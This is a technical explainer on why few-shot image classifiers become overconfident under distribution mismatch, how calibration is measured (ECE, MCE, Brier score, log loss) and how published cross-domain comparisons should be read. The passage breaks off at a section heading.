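# Overconfidence of few-shot classifiers under distribution mismatch: causes, measurement and calibration

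## Few-shot classifiers, confidence and distribution mismatch

Few-shot classifiers learn to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples of each. An ordinary image classifier trained from scratch on five pictures of a new plant disease would mostly memorise them. Few-shot classifiers avoid this by building on earlier training, usually on many small classification problems. Like most classifiers, they output a probability with each answer, which people use to decide whether to act on the answer or get a second opinion. But the training problems often differ from the real one. A classifier tends to make more mistakes on unfamiliar problems, and its probabilities don't necessarily fall to match.

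Much current work starts from vision-language models, large networks pretrained on images and text. *Confidence-calibrated covariate shift correction for few-shot classification in Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls them the new mainstay of the field and names overconfidence on novel data as one of their two main problems. But the subject's vocabulary comes from work on smaller models, and two methods from 2017 are simple enough to work through by hand.

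### One task, two classifiers

The basic unit is the task, also called an episode. Take a 5-way 5-shot task, which has five classes and five labelled images of each. Those 25 images are the support set. Further images of the same five classes make up the query set, and the classifier has to label them. (In general an N-way K-shot task has N classes and K support examples per class.)

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) proposed the prototypical network in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. It is a metric-based method, meaning that it labels a query by its distance to the support examples in a learned feature space. A neural network $f_\phi$ turns every image into a feature vector. For each class $k$, the method averages the five support vectors to get a prototype:

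$$c_k = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f_\phi(x_i)$$

It then measures the squared distance $d_k = \|f_\phi(x) - c_k\|^2$ from the query $x$ to each of the five prototypes, and a softmax turns the distances into probabilities:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j}}$$

If the five squared distances are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, the nearest class gets a probability of 0.70, the runner-up gets 0.26, and the other three share the rest. Doubling all five squared distances would leave the ranking unchanged but raise the top probability to 0.88, so the scale of the feature space can affect confidence without affecting accuracy.

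Snell and colleagues show that the softmax is equivalent to a statistical model in which each class forms a round Gaussian cloud centred on its prototype, with all clouds the same width and all classes equally common. If the features fit that model, the probabilities are correct. If they don't, or if the prototype estimated from five examples is in the wrong place, the formula still returns probabilities, but they may be wrong.

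Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, handles the same 25 images quite differently. It is an optimisation-based method: it briefly retrains the whole network on the support set. The network is an ordinary classifier with five outputs and a learned set of starting weights $\theta$. MAML computes the classification loss $L_S$ on the support images and moves the weights a small step downhill, with step size $\alpha$:

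$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_S(\theta)$$

After a few such steps, the adapted network labels each query. It gives every class a raw score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the five logits into probabilities. In a prototypical network, the negative squared distances serve as logits. On miniImageNet, a standard benchmark of 100 everyday image classes, Finn and colleagues used five steps of size 0.01 during training and ten at test time. Each step raises the probability the network assigns to the support labels it is adapting to, which can make it overconfident.

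In 5-way 5-shot tasks on the original version of that benchmark, the prototypical network labelled 68.2% of queries correctly and MAML 63.1%. Each method got roughly a third of the answers wrong, so a user needs a way to tell which ones.

### What meta-training rewards

The feature extractor $f_\phi$ and the starting weights $\theta$ both come from meta-training, which is training on many tasks so that the model can learn a new one from few examples. A program picks some classes at random from a pool of training classes and splits a few images of each into a support set $S$ and a query set $Q$. The model adapts to the support set and predicts the queries. Since the program knows the query labels, it can score each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. Meta-training lowers this loss on average over queries and over training tasks:

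$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(S,Q)\sim P_{\text{train}}}\left[\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q} -\log p_\phi(y \mid x, S)\right]$$

MAML learns initial weights $\theta$ by minimizing the loss of the adapted weights $\theta'$, so that a few gradient steps from $\theta$ lead to good predictions on images outside the support set.

This objective rewards accurate probabilities as well as right answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that expected log loss reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. For example, if a classifier is right 70% of the time on a two-class problem, its average loss is 0.76 if it always reports 0.9 confidence in its answer and 0.61 if it always reports 0.7.

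This objective has two limitations. First, a large network can overfit the log loss. Once it labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues observed this in an ordinary 110-layer image classifier. During part of training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test log loss rose. Overconfidence can therefore appear without any distribution mismatch. Second, the objective rewards calibrated probabilities only on average over tasks from $P_{\text{train}}$ and does not cover other kinds of tasks.

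### Confidence, calibration and the ECE

Confidence is the probability that a classifier gives to the class it predicts, 0.70 in the example with five distances. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. A single prediction is simply right or wrong, so calibration is always a property of a set of predictions. The same goes for overconfidence, which means that confidence exceeds accuracy on average over a stated set. For a few-shot classifier the statement has to cover the tasks too: which classes, from what source, and with how many shots.

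The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. It gets 42 of the 60 right, so its accuracy on them is 0.7 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. It gets 24 of the 40 right, an accuracy of 0.6, so the gap for that group is zero.

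$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.12$$

Mean confidence here is 0.78 and overall accuracy 0.66, so the classifier is also overconfident by 0.12. The two figures agree only because neither bin is underconfident. If 32 of the 40 less confident predictions had been right instead of 24, the ECE would rise to 0.20 while average overconfidence would shrink to 0.04, because the ECE ignores the direction of each gap. (It has other weaknesses, such as its dependence on the choice of bins.)

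In the few-shot literature, "distribution calibration" usually means correcting estimated feature statistics to raise accuracy. *Free Lunch for Few-Shot Learning* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2021) does this by borrowing means and covariances from similar classes with plenty of data. Confidence calibration has a different aim, which is to make confidence match accuracy.

### How a task can fail to match

If accuracy drops by 15 points on an unfamiliar kind of task and mean confidence doesn't change, overconfidence grows by 15 points. Most research on mismatched few-shot tasks has measured only accuracy. Even for ordinary image classifiers, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes calibration under shift as still largely under-studied. The accuracy results still show where confidence would have to fall, and by how much, to keep overconfidence from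 growing.

Support and query images can come from different distributions within a single task, for example when a camera deteriorates or the lighting changes after someone has collected the support images. Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation*, call this support-query shift. They built benchmarks for it by applying different image corruptions to the two sets, such as noise to the support images and altered contrast to the queries. On corrupted miniImageNet (5-way 5-shot), an ordinary prototypical network scored 47.6%. Their own method, which moves the support features towards the query features before averaging them, scored 59.9%, compared with 75.2% when support and query images came from the same distribution. Classes and corruptions were new to the model in both conditions, so the mismatch between support and query accounts for the 15-point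 gap. On a similar benchmark of smaller images, the gap was 39 points.

A weaker form of this mismatch arises by chance, without any corruption. Five support photographs of a dog may all show it from the front while the queries show it from behind. Kim and Yun (2022), in *Calibration of Few-Shot Classification Tasks*, point out that meta-training treats all tasks equally even though the support set represents the queries poorly in some of them.

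In **a new domain**, support and query images match each other but come from a different source than the training tasks. Researchers commonly test this case by meta-training on miniImageNet and then evaluating on specialised images. *Random Registers for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2025) uses photographs of diseased crops, satellite images, close-ups of skin lesions and chest X-rays. The crop photographs are still natural images, the satellite images are in colour but lack perspective, and the X-rays have little in common with anything in miniImageNet. Because the feature extractor learned to separate everyday objects, it may give two different lung conditions nearly identical features.

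**Corrupted inputs.** Noise, blur or poor contrast can degrade familiar kinds of images. If the corruption affects both the support and query images, the task behaves much like one from a new domain. If it starts only after the support set is complete, it causes support-query shift, which Bennequin and colleagues found to be much harder. Anyone claiming that a method copes with corruption therefore needs to specify which images were corrupted.

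**A different number of shots or classes.** A prototypical network will run on a task with any number of classes and shots, but it doesn't run equally well on all of them. Cao, Law and Fidler (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, found that a network trained on 10-shot tasks did 9 percentage points worse on 1-shot tasks than a network trained on 1-shot tasks. The reason is easiest to see in the variance. Let $\Sigma_c$ be the spread of features within a class. A prototype that averages $k$ examples has variance $\Sigma_c/k$, so the difference between a query and the prototype of its own class has variance

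$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)\Sigma_c$$

This is $1.1\,\Sigma_c$ with ten shots and $2\,\Sigma_c$ with one. Training with ten shots does little to make the network keep each class compact, because averaging the examples hides much of their spread. The spread reappears at test time when there is only one example and nothing to average.

Changing the number of classes directly changes confidence. In the example with distances 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, removing the second-nearest class would raise the top probability from 0.70 to 0.93, even though the feature vectors stay the same. Accuracy also tends to rise with fewer classes, but it need not rise with confidence. Standard practice deliberately uses different numbers of classes in training and testing. Snell and colleagues trained on 20-way tasks for their 5-way 5-shot test because harder training tasks gave better accuracy. MAML is less flexible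 because a network with five outputs can't handle a seven-class task without a new last layer.

### New classes are already a shift

In the remaining case, which is the most common, the test tasks use new classes from the same dataset. miniImageNet, for example, has 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, with no overlap. This setting may still involve a mismatch, although much meta-learning theory assumes that training and test tasks come from one distribution.

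Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, argue that this is a mistake. They call an evaluation in-distribution if training and test tasks are independent draws from the same distribution over tasks, and out-of-distribution otherwise. By this definition, benchmarks with disjoint training and test classes are out-of-distribution. If 5-way tasks were drawn at random from all 100 miniImageNet classes, the chance that one task used only the 64 training classes would be about one in ten. Meta-training uses thousands of tasks, so the chance that all of them would avoid the other 36 classes is effectively zero.

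The training tasks all share the same 64 classes, so they are not independent draws from the wider population. This holds even though the split into 64, 16 and 20 classes is random and any single test task, taken alone, is no stranger than a training task. The 64 classes yield about 900 million ordered 5-way tasks, but as evidence about unseen classes these tasks amount to a sample of 64. Unseen classes alone do not make a benchmark out-of-distribution, however. In one of the in-distribution benchmarks that Setlur and colleagues built, each task sorts shoe images by a pair of attributes, and 16 of the attribute pairs in the test tasks never appeared in training. The benchmark is still in-distribution because the same random process generated both sets of tasks.

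This distinction changes which methods do best. On the shoe benchmark with 50 training tasks, prototypical networks reached 77.7% accuracy, against 74.1% for a method that fits a support vector machine (SVM) to the support features. On miniImageNet the order flipped, with the SVM method ahead by 77.7% to 76.2%. Training on more classes per task than the test uses, as Snell and colleagues recommend, improved accuracy on new classes but reduced it on new tasks from the training classes. None of these results measure confidence, and the formal argument shows that the two task distributions differ but not how much less reliable confidence becomes. New classes from the same dataset are probably a milder shift than chest X-rays, but an ECE measured on miniImageNet's test classes is still measured under mismatch.

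The validation classes also have this problem. Setlur and colleagues tracked a prototypical network through training and found that its accuracy was consistently higher on validation classes than on test classes. After epoch 30, test accuracy began to fall while validation accuracy mostly held or rose, and ranking the saved models by validation accuracy correlated slightly negatively (about −0.12) with ranking them by test accuracy. The calibration methods that Guo and colleagues studied fit their corrections on held-out validation data and assume that it shares a distribution with the test data, which is false in few-shot benchmarks with disjoint classes.

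## Measuring calibration on tasks unlike the training tasks

Measuring calibration under mismatch takes five steps: choosing the shift, sampling tasks from it, deciding whether to pool them, computing the measures, and reading the reliability diagram. A poor choice at any step can make an unreliable classifier look reliable. The main published comparison is also harder to interpret because some of its scores describe classifiers whose confidence the researchers had already corrected.

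### Choosing the shift

In a common test of a new domain, a model meta-trains on the everyday objects in miniImageNet and is then tested on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. It has to distinguish five species, given five photographs of each. *Bayesian Meta-Learning for the Few-Shot Setting via Deep Kernels* (Patacchiola, Turner and colleagues, 2019) used this test to compare accuracy. Later work on calibration adopted this set-up, including a split of CUB into 100 training, 50 validation and 50 test species.

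A cross-domain score needs a baseline, and two are sensible. The first is the same method tested on new miniImageNet classes, which keeps the training data fixed and changes the test tasks. The second is the same method meta-trained on birds, which keeps the test tasks fixed and changes the training data. In Patacchiola's 5-way 5-shot results, a prototypical network trained on miniImageNet scores 52.2% on bird tasks from CUB. It scores 64.1% on new miniImageNet classes, and 75.9% on the bird tasks when trained on other birds instead. The cross-domain score is therefore 12 points below the first baseline and 24 below the second. The 12-point drop is what someone would see on moving an existing model to birds. The 24-point difference better estimates the effect of the mismatch itself, because bird tasks may be easier or harder than miniImageNet tasks for reasons unrelated to training.

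The number of classes and shots should stay the same throughout, because changing either would mix a second effect into the comparison.

### Sampling the tasks

For each test task, a program draws five species at random from the 50 test species, five support images of each, and usually 15 more images of each as queries. That gives 75 predictions per task, or 225,000 over the usual 3,000 tasks. If the predictions were independent, the sampling error of an ordinary ECE would be tiny.

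The predictions aren't independent, because they all come from 50 species and about 2,900 photographs, and the 75 predictions in a task share one support set. Error bars that treat them as independent will be much too narrow. Retraining also adds variation. Patacchiola and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, and the standard deviation of the 5-shot ECE ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0067 depending on the method, so a difference of a few thousandths between two methods may well be noise.

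### Pooling the tasks or keeping them apart

Suppose a classifier reports a confidence of 0.8 for every query in two tasks. It gets 95% of the queries right in the first task and 65% in the second. If the tasks are the same size, the pooled accuracy is 80%, which matches the confidence exactly:

$$\text{pooled ECE} = |0.80 - 0.80| = 0$$

$$\text{per-task ECE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|0.95-0.80| + |0.65-0.80|\bigr) = 0.15$$

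Both numbers are correct. The pooled figure matters to someone who runs a service over thousands of tasks and cares about the total number of errors. But a botanist classifying one set of five plant diseases has only one task, and if it is the second one, her classifier is overconfident by 15 points. Mismatch adds to this problem because the features can fit some unfamiliar tasks much worse than others.

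The obvious response is to compute the ECE separately for each task and average the results. Unfortunately, the per-task ECE is very noisy. If 75 predictions spread evenly over ten bins, each bin holds seven or eight. Take a perfectly calibrated bin, where confidence and true accuracy are both 0.8. The number of correct answers among $n$ predictions still varies by chance, and the expected gap is roughly

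$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\text{acc} - 0.8\bigr| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

For $n = 7.5$ this is about 0.12, and the exact binomial values for seven and eight predictions are 0.126 and 0.117. A perfectly calibrated classifier would therefore have a per-task ECE of around 0.1. Averaging over thousands of tasks doesn't remove this error, because the absolute value makes every chance deviation positive. Using more bins increases it. *Gaussian Process Meta Few-shot Classifier Learning via Linear Discriminant Laplace Approximation* (Kim and Hospedales, 2021) gives 20 bins as an example, which would leave about four predictions in each bin and an expected gap of 0.16.

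It's better to drop the bins and keep the sign. For each task, subtract accuracy from mean confidence over all 75 queries. At an accuracy of 0.8, chance gives this difference a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.16/75} = 0.046$. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 across tasks, the part that chance doesn't explain is

$$\sqrt{0.10^2 - 0.046^2} \approx 0.089$$

In this example the classifier's overconfidence really does vary by about nine points from task to task, however good its pooled ECE looks. (The calculation assumes that queries are independent once the classes and support set are fixed, which is roughly true when a program samples them at random.)

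Several of the published ECEs below are under 0.01. These figures must come from predictions pooled across tasks, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier couldn't score that low on a single task with 75 queries. They are therefore little evidence that confidence is right within any particular task.

### What the other measures add

The ECE is an average over bins, so a small group of very bad predictions can disappear in it. Suppose 980 of 1,000 predictions are perfectly calibrated and the other 20 have a confidence of 0.95 but are right only half the time. The ECE is $0.02 \times 0.45 = 0.009$, which looks excellent. The maximum calibration error (MCE) takes the largest gap instead of the average:

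$$\text{MCE} = \max_{m}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The maximum calibration error (MCE) here is 0.45. This matters if people act only on the most confident answers, since those 20 predictions may be the ones they act on. But the MCE can come from a bin with a handful of predictions, where the gap is mostly chance, so it's only useful alongside the bin counts.

Neither measure shows whether the predictions are any use. A 5-way classifier that always gives each class a probability of 0.2 is right 20% of the time, so its ECE and MCE are both zero. The Brier score and the log loss would expose it. The Brier score uses the probabilities of all the classes and the log loss uses the probability of the true class, whereas the ECE and MCE use only the probability of the predicted class. For a query with true class $y$ and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$,

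$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]\bigr)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\log p_y$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The reported score is the average over queries, and lower is better. As with the log loss, a classifier gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the true probabilities.

The table below gives the four measures for made-up 5-way classifiers. Each classifier assigns its predicted class the same confidence on every example and splits the remaining probability evenly among the other four classes.

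| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | MCE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.35 |
| 0.999 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.49 |

The first two classifiers have the same ECE, but the second has a much better Brier score and log loss. In the last two rows, raising confidence from 0.95 to 0.999 barely changes the Brier score, which can't exceed 2 for any query, but it nearly doubles the log loss, making it worse than that of an uninformative classifier. Log loss has no upper limit, so it is the better measure if a very confident mistake would be disastrous. But this also means a few queries can dominate it, so the Brier score is steadier for comparing methods.

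But neither score can replace the ECE, because both get worse on harder tasks even if calibration stays perfect. A higher Brier score in a new domain may only mean that accuracy fell. None of the four measures gives the direction of the error, so detecting overconfidence also requires computing mean confidence minus accuracy.

### Reading the reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its mean confidence. Points lie on the diagonal where the classifier is calibrated, below it where the classifier is overconfident, and above it where it is underconfident. For the 100 predictions in the previous section's ECE example, the diagram would show one point on the diagonal at a confidence of 0.6 and one well below it at 0.9, so the classifier is overconfident only in its more confident answers.

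In a five-way few-shot task, the top class always has a probability of at least 0.2, so the reliability diagram's bins below that are empty and its leftmost points often rest on few predictions. Pooling tasks can also hide opposite errors. For example, the two tasks with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.65 would produce a single point exactly on the diagonal. Plotting separate curves for, say, the tasks with the highest and lowest mean confidence would expose some of these errors, but not in this example, because both tasks have the same confidence.

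The diagram is particularly useful when the ECE and MCE lead to different conclusions. One version of the method in *Revisiting Logistic-softmax Likelihood in Bayesian Meta-learning for Few-shot Classification* (Ke, Cao and colleagues, 2023) had an ECE of 0.018 but an MCE of 0.223 on CUB. The paper's diagrams show that versions trained this way tend to be underconfident at the low end of the confidence range. For most users, this matters much less than an equally large gap at the high end would.

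### The comparison from miniImageNet to CUB

Ke and colleagues also published the most complete comparison of calibration on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. It covers 5-way 5-shot tasks in three settings: training and testing on CUB, training and testing on miniImageNet, and training on miniImageNet and testing on CUB. Each score comes from 3,000 random test tasks. All the methods use small networks, and most use the same four-layer one. Ke and colleagues ran only their own method, CDKT, and copied the other calibration scores from *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes* (Snell and Zemel, 2020).

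Feature Transfer trains an ordinary classifier and then fits a new last layer to the support set, and Baseline++ does the same with cosine similarities. Matching networks compare a query with individual support examples instead of prototypes. RelationNet learns the comparison function. Bayesian MAML averages the predictions of several adapted models, and its "Chaser" variant uses a different training objective. DKT, logistic softmax, OVE and CDKT are Gaussian process classifiers, which average over many functions that fit the support set. The table shows results for OVE trained with the objective that rewards good query predictions, and for logistic softmax and CDKT trained with one that rewards fitting all the labels in a task.

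| Method | ECE, CUB | ECE, miniImageNet | ECE, miniImageNet to CUB | MCE, miniImageNet to CUB | Accuracy, miniImageNet | Accuracy, miniImageNet to CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | 0.421 | 0.395 | 0.315 | 0.537 | 66.2% | 57.3% |
| Feature Transfer | 0.187 | 0.368 | 0.275 | 0.646 | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| DKT | 0.187 | 0.287 | 0.236 | 0.426 | 62.9% | 55.7% |
| RelationNet | 0.438 | 0.330 | 0.234 | 0.554 | 64.2% | 51.8% |
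| Logistic softmax | 0.371 | 0.277 | 0.220 | 0.513 | 59.9% | 50.3% |
| Bayesian MAML (Chaser) | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0.066 | 0.260 | 59.2% | 51.5% |
| Bayesian MAML | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.048 | 0.077 | 62.6% | 51.4% |
| Matching networks | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.079 | 62.7% | 50.7% |
| OVE | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.032 | 67.1% | 57.2% |
| Prototypical network | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 64.1% | 52.2% |
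| CDKT | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 63.8% | 55.7% |

(Feature Transfer and DKT have identical ECEs on CUB, and identical MCEs too. That may be a copying slip, so I wouldn't rest anything on those two cells.)

I think two things are wrong with a quick reading of the results, which suggests that the top five methods are badly overconfident on unfamiliar tasks and the bottom six are fine.

### Did anyone tune the temperature first?

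Before scoring a classifier, researchers sometimes tune its temperature, the number that divides all the logits, by minimising the log loss on a separate set of labelled tasks. This is legitimate, but the resulting ECE describes the tuned classifier rather than the original. If the tuning tasks come from the new domain, tuning also requires extra labels from that domain, which someone with only 25 labelled images may not have.

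Patacchiola and colleagues tuned each method's temperature on 3,000 random tasks and then measured the ECE on a separate set of 3,000 test tasks, all from CUB. They don't name the split that supplied the tuning tasks, and later authors who say they follow the same protocol have interpreted it differently. Ke and colleagues tuned on the validation set, while Kim and Hospedales drew both sets of 3,000 tasks from the CUB test set.

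Those two versions differ more than they seem to. With 50 test species and 3,000 tuning tasks, each species appears in about 300 tasks. Each of these tasks uses 20 of the species' roughly 59 photographs, so almost every test photograph has already been used to set the temperature, about 100 times on average. The temperature therefore reflects how accurate the classifier is on these particular species, which someone applying it to a new domain wouldn't know. This isn't overfitting in the usual sense, because a single number can't memorise photographs.

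In the cross-domain setting, tuning on validation tasks has much the same effect. Patacchiola and colleagues take the training classes from miniImageNet and both the validation and test classes from CUB. Ke and colleagues follow the same set-up, so CDKT's cross-domain ECE of 0.007 was measured after a temperature had been fitted on bird tasks. The 50 validation species have about 2,900 labelled photographs in total. The score therefore measures how well a single temperature can calibrate the method on new bird species when plenty of labelled photographs of other birds are available. It doesn't measure how overconfident the method was on birds before that correction.

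The other rows depend on whether Snell and Zemel tuned a temperature, which their paper doesn't mention. Their code repository, *ove polya gamma gp*, is a fork of Patacchiola's according to its README, so it could include a tuning step from the original. The best evidence is the 5-shot ECE on CUB, which both groups measured for several of the same methods. Snell and Zemel ran Patacchiola's code for these.

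| Method | Patacchiola and colleagues, after tuning | Snell and Zemel |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | 0.020 | 0.421 |
| RelationNet | 0.028 | 0.438 |
| DKT | 0.012 | 0.187 |
| Prototypical network | 0.009 | 0.034 |
| Matching networks | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Feature Transfer | 0.184 | 0.187 |

The two figures differ by a factor of 20 for Baseline++ and 16 for RelationNet, which would be hard to explain if both groups had tuned. The DKT rows use slightly different versions of the method, but that probably can't explain a gap of that size either. Tuning seems to have had no effect on Feature Transfer, and I don't have a good explanation for that. Overall, I think Snell and Zemel's scores are very likely raw, with maybe 90% probability. The main alternative is that they ran a tuning step and it failed for some methods.

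If so, the comparison mixes raw scores for ten methods with a corrected score for CDKT. CDKT's lead over Baseline++ in the cross-domain column, 0.007 against 0.315, is then almost no evidence that it is the better method, because tuning alone lowered Baseline++'s score to 0.020 on CUB. The prototypical network's 0.009 is more interesting because it was probably achieved without correction.

Even the raw scores come from models with some exposure to the new domain. Patacchiola and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose the training epoch, and Snell and Zemel used it to decide when to stop training. In the cross-domain setting, validation accuracy is measured on birds. As the previous section described, validation and test accuracy can diverge late in training, so a user without labelled birds might well end up with a different model.

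### Large errors in the wrong direction

The second problem is that a high ECE needn't mean overconfidence. Accuracy puts a limit on how much of the ECE overconfidence can supply. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the overconfident bins contribute at most

$$\sum_{m:\,\text{conf} > \text{acc}} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(1 - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

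Baseline++ is right 78.5% of the time on CUB, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.215 of its ECE of 0.421. At least 0.206 must therefore come from underconfidence. By the same calculation, underconfidence contributes at least 0.220 for RelationNet and 0.117 for logistic softmax.

These are minimums, and I guess that nearly all of the error is underconfidence. A cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Even if the query has a similarity of 1 to the right class and 0 to the other four, a plain softmax gives the right class a probability of only $e/(e+4) = 0.40$. Unless the method first multiplies the similarities by a large enough number, its confidence will be low however accurate it is. Snell and Zemel similarly found that logistic softmax rarely produced a confidence above 0.4 when given random scores.

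In the cross-domain setting, accuracy is lower and the limit no longer settles the matter. But the change from miniImageNet to CUB points the same way. All five methods with an ECE above 0.2 on miniImageNet have a *lower* ECE on the unfamiliar bird tasks. Baseline++ loses 8.9 points of accuracy and its ECE falls by 8.0 points. Feature Transfer loses 10.2 points and its ECE falls by 9.3. This is what one would expect from underconfident classifiers whose confidence hardly changes, because their accuracy falls towards their confidence. An overconfident classifier with fixed confidence would have shown a rise of the same size. (They could instead be overconfident classifiers whose confidence fell about twice as fast as their accuracy, but it would be strange for that to happen in all five.)

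The methods with the largest cross-domain ECEs are probably underconfident, and the drop in their ECE on birds isn't evidence of robustness. On even harder domains, their ECE might keep falling until accuracy dropped below confidence, and then start to rise.

The methods with small ECEs are more informative, because the gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE. The prototypical network's mean confidence must be between 0.606 and 0.676 on miniImageNet and between 0.513 and 0.531 on birds. Its confidence therefore fell by at least 7 points, while its accuracy fell by 12. OVE's confidence also fell by at least 7 points, while its accuracy fell by 10.

 

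Calibration worsened modestly on birds for four of the six methods in the lower half of the table (both versions of Bayesian MAML, matching networks and OVE), with ECE rising by 1 to 6 points. For matching networks and OVE, confidence fell by most of the amount that accuracy did. Bird photographs are still natural images, though, and severely corrupted images give very different results.

### The corruption test

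Snell and Zemel also tested the methods on damaged images. They applied Gaussian noise, impulse noise or defocus blur to both the support and query images at severity 5, which they label severe. For each condition, they ran 1,000 random 5-way 5-shot tasks and reported accuracy and the Brier score. The table shows their miniImageNet results beside the ECE on clean images.

| Method | ECE, clean | Accuracy, Gaussian noise | Brier, Gaussian noise | Accuracy, blur | Brier, blur |
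|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | 0.395 | 23.8% | 0.797 | 35.9% | 0.761 |
| Feature Transfer | 0.368 | 22.6% | 0.799 | 33.1% | 0.791 |
| RelationNet | 0.330 | 23.7% | 0.800 | 30.1% | 0.790 |
| Prototypical network | 0.035 | 30.0% | 0.781 | 36.9% | 0.737 |
| Bayesian MAML | 0.027 | 20.5% | 0.963 | 30.6% | 0.808 |
| Bayesian MAML (Chaser) | 0.010 | 20.4% | 1.118 | 29.9% | 1.121 |
| OVE | 0.008 | 33.3% | 0.760 | 39.0% | 0.780 |

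Uniform probabilities give a Brier score of 0.8, and under Gaussian noise most of these methods do little better. In the extreme case, RelationNet trained on miniImageNet and tested on noisy CUB images has an accuracy of 20.00% and a Brier score of 0.800, which is what uniform probabilities would produce. Its ECE there would be close to zero even though its predictions would be no better than chance.

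The Chaser variant of Bayesian MAML has the opposite problem. Its accuracy under noise is also close to chance, but its Brier score is 1.118. Expanding the square in the Brier score gives

$$\text{Brier} = 1 + \sum_k p_k^2 - 2p_y$$

A classifier that guesses at random gives the true class a probability of 0.2 on average, so the average of $\sum_k p_k^2$ must be about $1.118 - 0.6 = 0.52$. That sum cannot exceed the largest probability, so mean confidence is at least 0.52. If the other four classes share the remaining probability evenly, it is closer to 0.70. Either way, the classifier is right about 20% of the time, so its confidence is more than 30 points too high. On clean miniImageNet tasks, its ECE was 0.010, the second lowest of the methods in this table.

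This method's good calibration on clean images therefore didn't carry over to noisy ones. Snell and Zemel conclude that Bayesian approaches tend to be robust to noise, which fits their results for OVE but not for either version of Bayesian MAML. Their implementation of Bayesian MAML may partly explain the discrepancy. The original code release covered only regression, so they wrote their own version for classification and adapted only the last layer to save time.

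OVE is more accurate than the prototypical network on blurred miniImageNet images (39.0% against 36.9%) but has a worse Brier score (0.780 against 0.737). The Brier score alone can't show whether OVE's probabilities are too high or too low, and Snell and Zemel give no ECE or mean confidence for the corrupted tasks. They also corrupted both the support and query images, so the test leaves out support-query shift, which can reduce accuracy even more.

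### A minimum standard for reporting

Most of the uncertainty in these comparisons would disappear if authors reported a few more numbers. For each kind of test task, a calibration result should include:

- **Raw and rescaled scores.** The raw score shows what a user would meet on first applying the classifier. The rescaled score shows how much of the error a single temperature can remove. The fitted temperature belongs beside them, since a value above 1 means that the correction lowered confidence.
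- **The source of the tuning tasks.** This means the dataset, the split, the number of labelled images, and whether any classes or images also appear in the test tasks. The same goes for the data used to choose the training epoch.
- **Accuracy and mean confidence.** Their difference gives the direction of the error. A Brier score or log loss should accompany them.
- **How the tasks were combined.** Readers need the number of tasks, queries and bins, whether the predictions were pooled, and how much the gap between confidence and accuracy varied from task to task.

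For a cross-domain test, it would be best to rescale the classifier's confidence twice, once using tasks from the training domain and once using tasks from the new domain. The first rescaling needs only the original training data, while the second needs labelled examples from the new domain. The difference between the two calibration scores shows how much those labels help.

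## Tracing overconfidence in distance-based classifiers

A prototypical network turns distances into probabilities at a fixed rate, which it learns from the training classes. If the classes of a new task are more spread out than the training classes, that rate is too high and the network is overconfident. The worked examples use a simple statistical model to show how large the error could be. They are derivations under stated assumptions, not measurements of real classifiers.

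### How distance becomes confidence

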